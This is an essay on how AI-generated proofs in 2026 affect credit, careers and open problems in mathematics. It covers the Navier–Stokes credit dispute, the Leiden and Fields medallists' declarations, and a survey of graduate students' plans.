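Mathematicians still get most of their credit for proofs. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, describes an unwritten code under which the best jobs go to the people who proved the hardest theorems, definitions earn no credit and exposition counts against you. He thinks this code used to work quite well. It limited favouritism, because committees could judge theorems objectively. It also rewarded new ideas, because settling a big conjecture almost always required one. A model can now produce such a proof without giving anybody a concept they can use.

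Bessis found his own best theorem on the morning of his last invited conference talk, in Lausanne, after he had left academia. He added it as an informal remark at the bottom of the final slide, hoping that some young mathematician would write out a proof and build it into a broader theory. He now thinks this was stupid, because claiming the result "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

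This is one man's account of one theorem, and perhaps nobody wanted it. Famous results attract people willing to explain them. Geelen, Oum and Liu, for example, explained machine proofs within weeks. The incentive matters more for results that are useful but not famous, such as the AI-generated proofs that remain unchecked on the Erdős problems website.

Bessis tells another story, about definitions. In a preprint he never submitted to a journal, he generalised the axioms of a small field called Garside theory. Once he had the right definitions, the main theorem was easy. One of those definitions later became the key ingredient in his proof of a well-known conjecture, and that proof made his reputation. He calls the version of himself who proved the conjecture a "social parasite" on the version who wrote the definitions. Since both were him, it hardly mattered which got the credit. If a company's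 model proves such a conjecture, the person who wrote the definitions may get nothing.

The pressure to publish makes this worse. A mentor of young researchers, writing for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, says that researchers could generate a sophisticated new paper in days with GPT-5.5 in May, and in hours or even minutes with GPT-5.6 by July. Universities that judge researchers by how fast and how much they publish therefore reward them for generating more such papers.

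### Are the good problems running out?

In September, Simon Willison (2026) quoted Terence Tao's warning that fruitful open problems are being mined "in a non-renewable fashion" and could become scarce. A solved problem can't be made open again, and mathematicians use open problems for more than finding answers.

Tim Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. The theorem states that no two positive cubes add up to a cube, and likewise for every higher power. Gowers began with the differences between successive cubes, hoping to see why none of them is itself a cube, and then took the differences of those differences:

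| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | 1 | 8 | 27 | 64 | 125 |
| Differences | 7 | 19 | 37 | 61 | |
| Differences again | 12 | 18 | 24 | | |
| And again | 6 | 6 | | | |

He did not prove the theorem, but he discovered that the nth powers always end in a row of the same number, n!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. He didn't know that Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. So people can learn from a problem that has already been solved, as long as they don't look up the answer. The shortage that Tao describes is more serious for doctoral students, who need a result that nobody has proved before.

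It is unclear how close the shortage is. Francesco Maggi (2026), in *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics*, points out that OpenAI mentioned trying 4,000 problems for its October release and reported success on hundreds of them. Most of the list apparently remains unsolved, though the remaining problems are not necessarily the fruitful ones. New theorems also raise new questions, but choosing good ones takes people who understand the theorems, and those people have fallen behind.

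Tao also warned that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas, which would reverse centuries of open science. He wrote that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to "flatten it" before the original project has reached its full potential. He wrote this during a dispute over one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### Buckmaster, OpenAI and Navier–Stokes

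The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether it can *blow up*, meaning some quantity, such as its speed, grows without limit in a finite time. A much simpler equation shows how blow-up can happen. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, at time t it is 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 at time 0.5 and 10 at time 0.9, and has no value at time 1.

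In real fluids, viscosity (internal friction) smooths the flow and works against a blow-up. The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity. In either case, mathematicians can also include *forcing*, an outside force that pushes on the fluid.

Nestor Guillen's *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026) describes two announcements. In the second week of September, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Levent Alpöge had found a blow-up for the three-dimensional Euler equations with forcing. He also made serious allegations of misconduct by OpenAI in the announcement. The next day, OpenAI announced a blow-up for the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations with forcing, which it said an internal model had found.

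Joseph Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that mathematicians were sharing rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof before the company announced it. OpenAI denied all the allegations. In *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, Engadget's Anna Washenko (2026) calls the credit for the result "murky".

OpenAI's theorem covers fluids with viscosity, unlike Buckmaster and Alpöge's, so the company did not simply republish their result. That difference doesn't settle the dispute in OpenAI's favour, because a group that has just handled the Euler equations would naturally try Navier–Stokes next. OpenAI announced its related theorem one day later, but the timing doesn't show that it took anything from them. Alpöge also works for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, so this was not simply a contest between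 a university and a company.

Buckmaster gave considerable credit to earlier ideas by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Guillen takes this as support for the view that language models let people use knowledge others have accumulated. On that view, mathematicians should be proud when a model produces a good idea. They can more easily feel proud, though, when the announcement names the people whose ideas the model used.

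Tao's worry about secrecy applies even if OpenAI broke no rule, because researchers who watched the episode have learned that talking about a half-finished project is risky. The same month, rumours about the Unique Games proof led Minzer and two students to rush out a paper they would have preferred to polish.

### What the two declarations ask

Mathematicians had begun organising before this dispute. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* came out of a conference in September 2025. A working group of 16 people spent eight months writing it, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners wrote *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) in about a week, and Tao posted it on his blog. He regretted that they had no time to consult more widely, but they considered the matter urgent.

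| | Leiden Declaration | Fields medallists' declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 June 2026 | 11 September 2026 |
| Signatures by 19 September | Over 4,000 | Over 7,000 |
| Mainly concerns | Mathematicians, their organisations, governments and companies | AI companies |
| Main requests | Disclose tools, credit sources, keep peer review, fund public laboratories | Don't treat open problems merely as benchmarks |

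The Leiden group asks individual mathematicians to take full responsibility for anything a model helped them write, and to consider whether protecting the profession's values is worth a delay in getting a result. It asks professional societies to demand that results appear in peer-reviewed publications, not just in press releases, and to oppose the use of authors' work as training data without their consent. It also asks companies that work with mathematicians to follow the standards mathematicians expect of their colleagues and to let employees speak openly about corporate policy, but it admits that mathematicians have no recognised role in companies' decisions.

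*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (第一财经, 2026) summarises the medallists' argument, which concentrates on how the race to solve problems affects mathematics. Like Tao in his August essay, the medallists regard the number of solved problems as only a rough measure of understanding. They warn that companies that produce true-or-false verdicts ever faster may destroy the conditions in which ideas develop. Rushed announcements leave no time to write a result up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. They also say that mathematicians set students problems largely to develop the skills that research needs, so the answer is often the least important part.

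Tao's signature was notable because he had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao now had mixed feelings about the video and thought the situation had become much worse. In the same week, other prominent mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which they had begun planning before the Navier–Stokes news.

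Gowers signed neither declaration, though he broadly supports the one from Leiden. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he fears that within a decade or two the literature could grow enormously without any community of people truly understanding it.

The computational biologist Lior Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees with the medallists about the companies but denies that mathematicians themselves have taken great care of students and ideas. Bessis's account of careers supports him. If departments had always rewarded explanation, companies would have found it harder to present a list of solved problems as progress in mathematics.

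### How the companies responded

OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to have answered either declaration point by point. The most direct reply from inside the industry is a personal one by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that ideas of what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, have changed before. It may take a whole community of mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, and Nguyen does not think that is necessarily bad. That may be right, but someone would have to pay those mathematicians for the work.

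The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026) reports that OpenAI invited top mathematicians to its San Francisco offices in early August to discuss what would be left for people to do. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that in mid-October the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic. The foundation allocates the money, which pays for workshops, checking AI-assisted results and work on professional standards. Grant holders also get access to models and computing power.

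Commenters on Tao's blog pointed out that $15 million would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdoctoral positions. Some also objected that the programme mostly helps the companies get their output understood and does little about young mathematicians' main worry, the lack of permanent jobs.

### Will young mathematicians stay?

On 29 October three doctoral students at MIT, including Dora Woodruff, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. They had planned only a small questionnaire to support a letter to their department. The main question was whether "the probability of you continuing in academic math after your PhD/postdoc" had increased or decreased "over the last couple of months" (Alberto Romero, *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, 2026).

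| Subject | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | Lower: 70% | Higher: 9% |
| Getting a tenure-track job | Harder: 76% | Easier: 7% |
| Motivation for research | Less: 77% | More: 10% |
| Using AI in research | Dislike: 55% | Like: 31% |

Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to. The 70% in the title includes anyone who became less sure of staying, not only those who plan to leave. Someone who went from 95% sure of staying to 90% counts the same as someone who went from 60% to 10%.

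People also chose whether to take part, and the authors say that the sample does not represent all mathematicians. Worried people may have been more likely to respond. If people whose chances had fallen were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 54%, and if three times as likely, about 44%. Either would be a large shift in a few months. The survey came out before Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

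AI may not be the only cause. *Before the Exodus?* describes a survey of 916 young biomedical scientists, taken soon after US science funding changed in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months before. Young American mathematicians may also be worried about funding. But the answers to the questions about motivation and about AI making jobs harder to get suggest that AI accounts for much of the change.

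Mathematicians' feelings may also have changed quickly. In July the reporter for Understanding AI was surprised that many of the mathematicians interviewed in Philadelphia were optimistic. The interviews took place before the autumn's announcements, and some were with senior professors, who already have permanent jobs.

More than half of the respondents in a survey reported by DeepTech would rather leave the profession if the only work left were digesting and explaining AI proofs. Most said they had chosen mathematics to understand a field deeply and to create or appreciate beauty, while solving problems came third. They want to reach understanding through their own work, and they doubt that any funder would support a large number of people to explain machine proofs, which models may soon do as well. One respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. You can cross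 it safely, but if you have never touched the rock in the valley, you won't know why the bridge has to be there.

Some said they already do a version of this job. Professors had repeatedly sent one of them AI-generated proofs to check. Others had asked their supervisors questions and been told to ask AI.

Gireeja Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, describes similar conversations at Berkeley. The day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, a student came to talk about what it meant and said they needed "some therapy". Another no longer felt like putting in any effort, because the models could do everything from a prompt. Ranade asks how to make sure that challenging jobs still exist and that enough students want to train for them. Economists would call a supply of trained experts a *public good*, because everybody benefits from it but no single employer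 gains enough to pay for it.

Advice to students varies. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo (2026), in *What should we tell our students?*, tells them to keep calm and carry on studying mathematics, and warns colleagues that students are making their decisions now. Bessis, in *Letter to a PhD student*, expects traditional career strategies for intellectuals to stop working. Both could be right if studying mathematics remains worthwhile but a list of theorems no longer leads to a job.

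### More mathematicians or fewer?

Maggi describes two possible futures for expertise. In the "golden age", universities use models to make a new generation of scientists more capable, and research stays open and independent. In the "dark age", output also rises spectacularly at first, but independent human research weakens. A few people or organisations come to produce most new knowledge, and they understand less and less of it. Maggi expects a mixture of the two and thinks institutions' choices will decide the proportions.

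Maggi concludes that society will need many more mathematicians, partly because current models' translations of formal proofs into ordinary language seem to get messier and less faithful as the proofs get longer. If so, the most important results need the most human study. Maggi admits that this pattern may not last, and Liu's prose version of the Riemann proof, written with help from models, suggests it might not.

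Models may also depend on the people they could displace. Maggi notes that the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis have a vast literature, written by hundreds of brilliant mathematicians. If models do best where people have already written a great deal, a shrinking profession would eventually leave them with less to work from. Nobody outside the AI companies can test this properly, because the companies don't disclose enough about how their models work.

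Po-Shen Loh's *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (2026) makes a more general argument that demand for human experts will continue. Loh wants every profession to adopt the principle that people should help humanity flourish. He observes that no species has ever surrendered control of its future to a much less capable one, so people who want to keep control of increasingly capable AI need human experts to lead, in mathematics as in other fields. He concludes that advances in AI will create more of these jobs than people can fill, and that the shortage will force AI to slow down.

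The argument is weakest where it assumes that institutions will pay for the experts they need. A university or company might agree with Loh's principle and still leave the expense to somebody else, as with any public good. One survey respondent, taking an administrator's point of view, compared a postdoc at $40,000 a year with $2,000 of AI use for a professor. Neither this comparison nor a department's annual budget includes what a postdoc learns and later teaches. Teaching may protect jobs for a while, since universities still need people in classrooms.

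Loh also cites economists who disagree. Joshua Gans sees the mathematicians' protests as a reaction by "incumbents" who are losing control of their field. This is partly right, since the people who signed the declarations did well under the old rules. But it describes the doctoral students poorly, because they have no position to defend yet.

### What could change the rewards?

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch (2026) want to replace the "ownership culture", in which mathematicians compete for priority, with one that values understanding, judgement and communication. They propose that hiring committees and graduate schools rely more on talks, discussion, oral exams, mentoring and joint work, instead of treating papers alone as decisive. A candidate who can't explain a proof will have trouble hiding that during an hour of questions. The drawback is that committees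 can favour a friend more easily when they judge a conversation than when they judge a theorem, which is the problem Bessis's code guarded against.

The German Mathematical Society gave the idea some official support on 13 November, when it declared that a mathematician's job is more than checking what machines produce and called for better conditions for young researchers. But according to DeepTech, most departments still have no clear rules even for evaluating research that used AI. Hiring also moves slowly, so it will take years to see whether people who explain well get more of the permanent jobs.

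An easier remedy would be to mark problems as solved but unexplained. A public label would show readers which results still carry the debt that Cohn describes, and would give whoever explains a result something definite to claim credit for. It might have rescued the theorem on Bessis's last slide. The website that hosts Axiom's paper on number fields already does something similar by listing the human understanding of it as "some parts". Labels are only a start, because they won't help anyone get a job unless hiring committees count them, and somebody has to judge when an explanation is good enough.

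Limits on AI in training are meant to protect the kind of learning Gowers got from his differences of cubes, but they don't have to be bans. Etingof's principle for young mathematicians is to make the most of AI "in order to know more mathematics", which allows a student to use a model for background and then attempt the problem alone. An oral exam would show whether the student had learned anything, whatever tools they used.

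Teachers have begun to experiment with AI in research training. For *All Quiet on the AI Front*, Defant, Hodges and Kravitz (2026) observed how undergraduates interacted with AI during a 2026 summer research programme in Duluth. Finding out whether students who train this way become good researchers would take years of follow-up.

At least one informal agreement not to use AI has already failed. One survey respondent described a research group that told a visiting academic about a problem it had worked on for months. They all agreed to solve it together without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed the head of the group a complete AI-generated proof. Such an agreement favours whoever breaks it, as long as credit goes to the first person with a proof.
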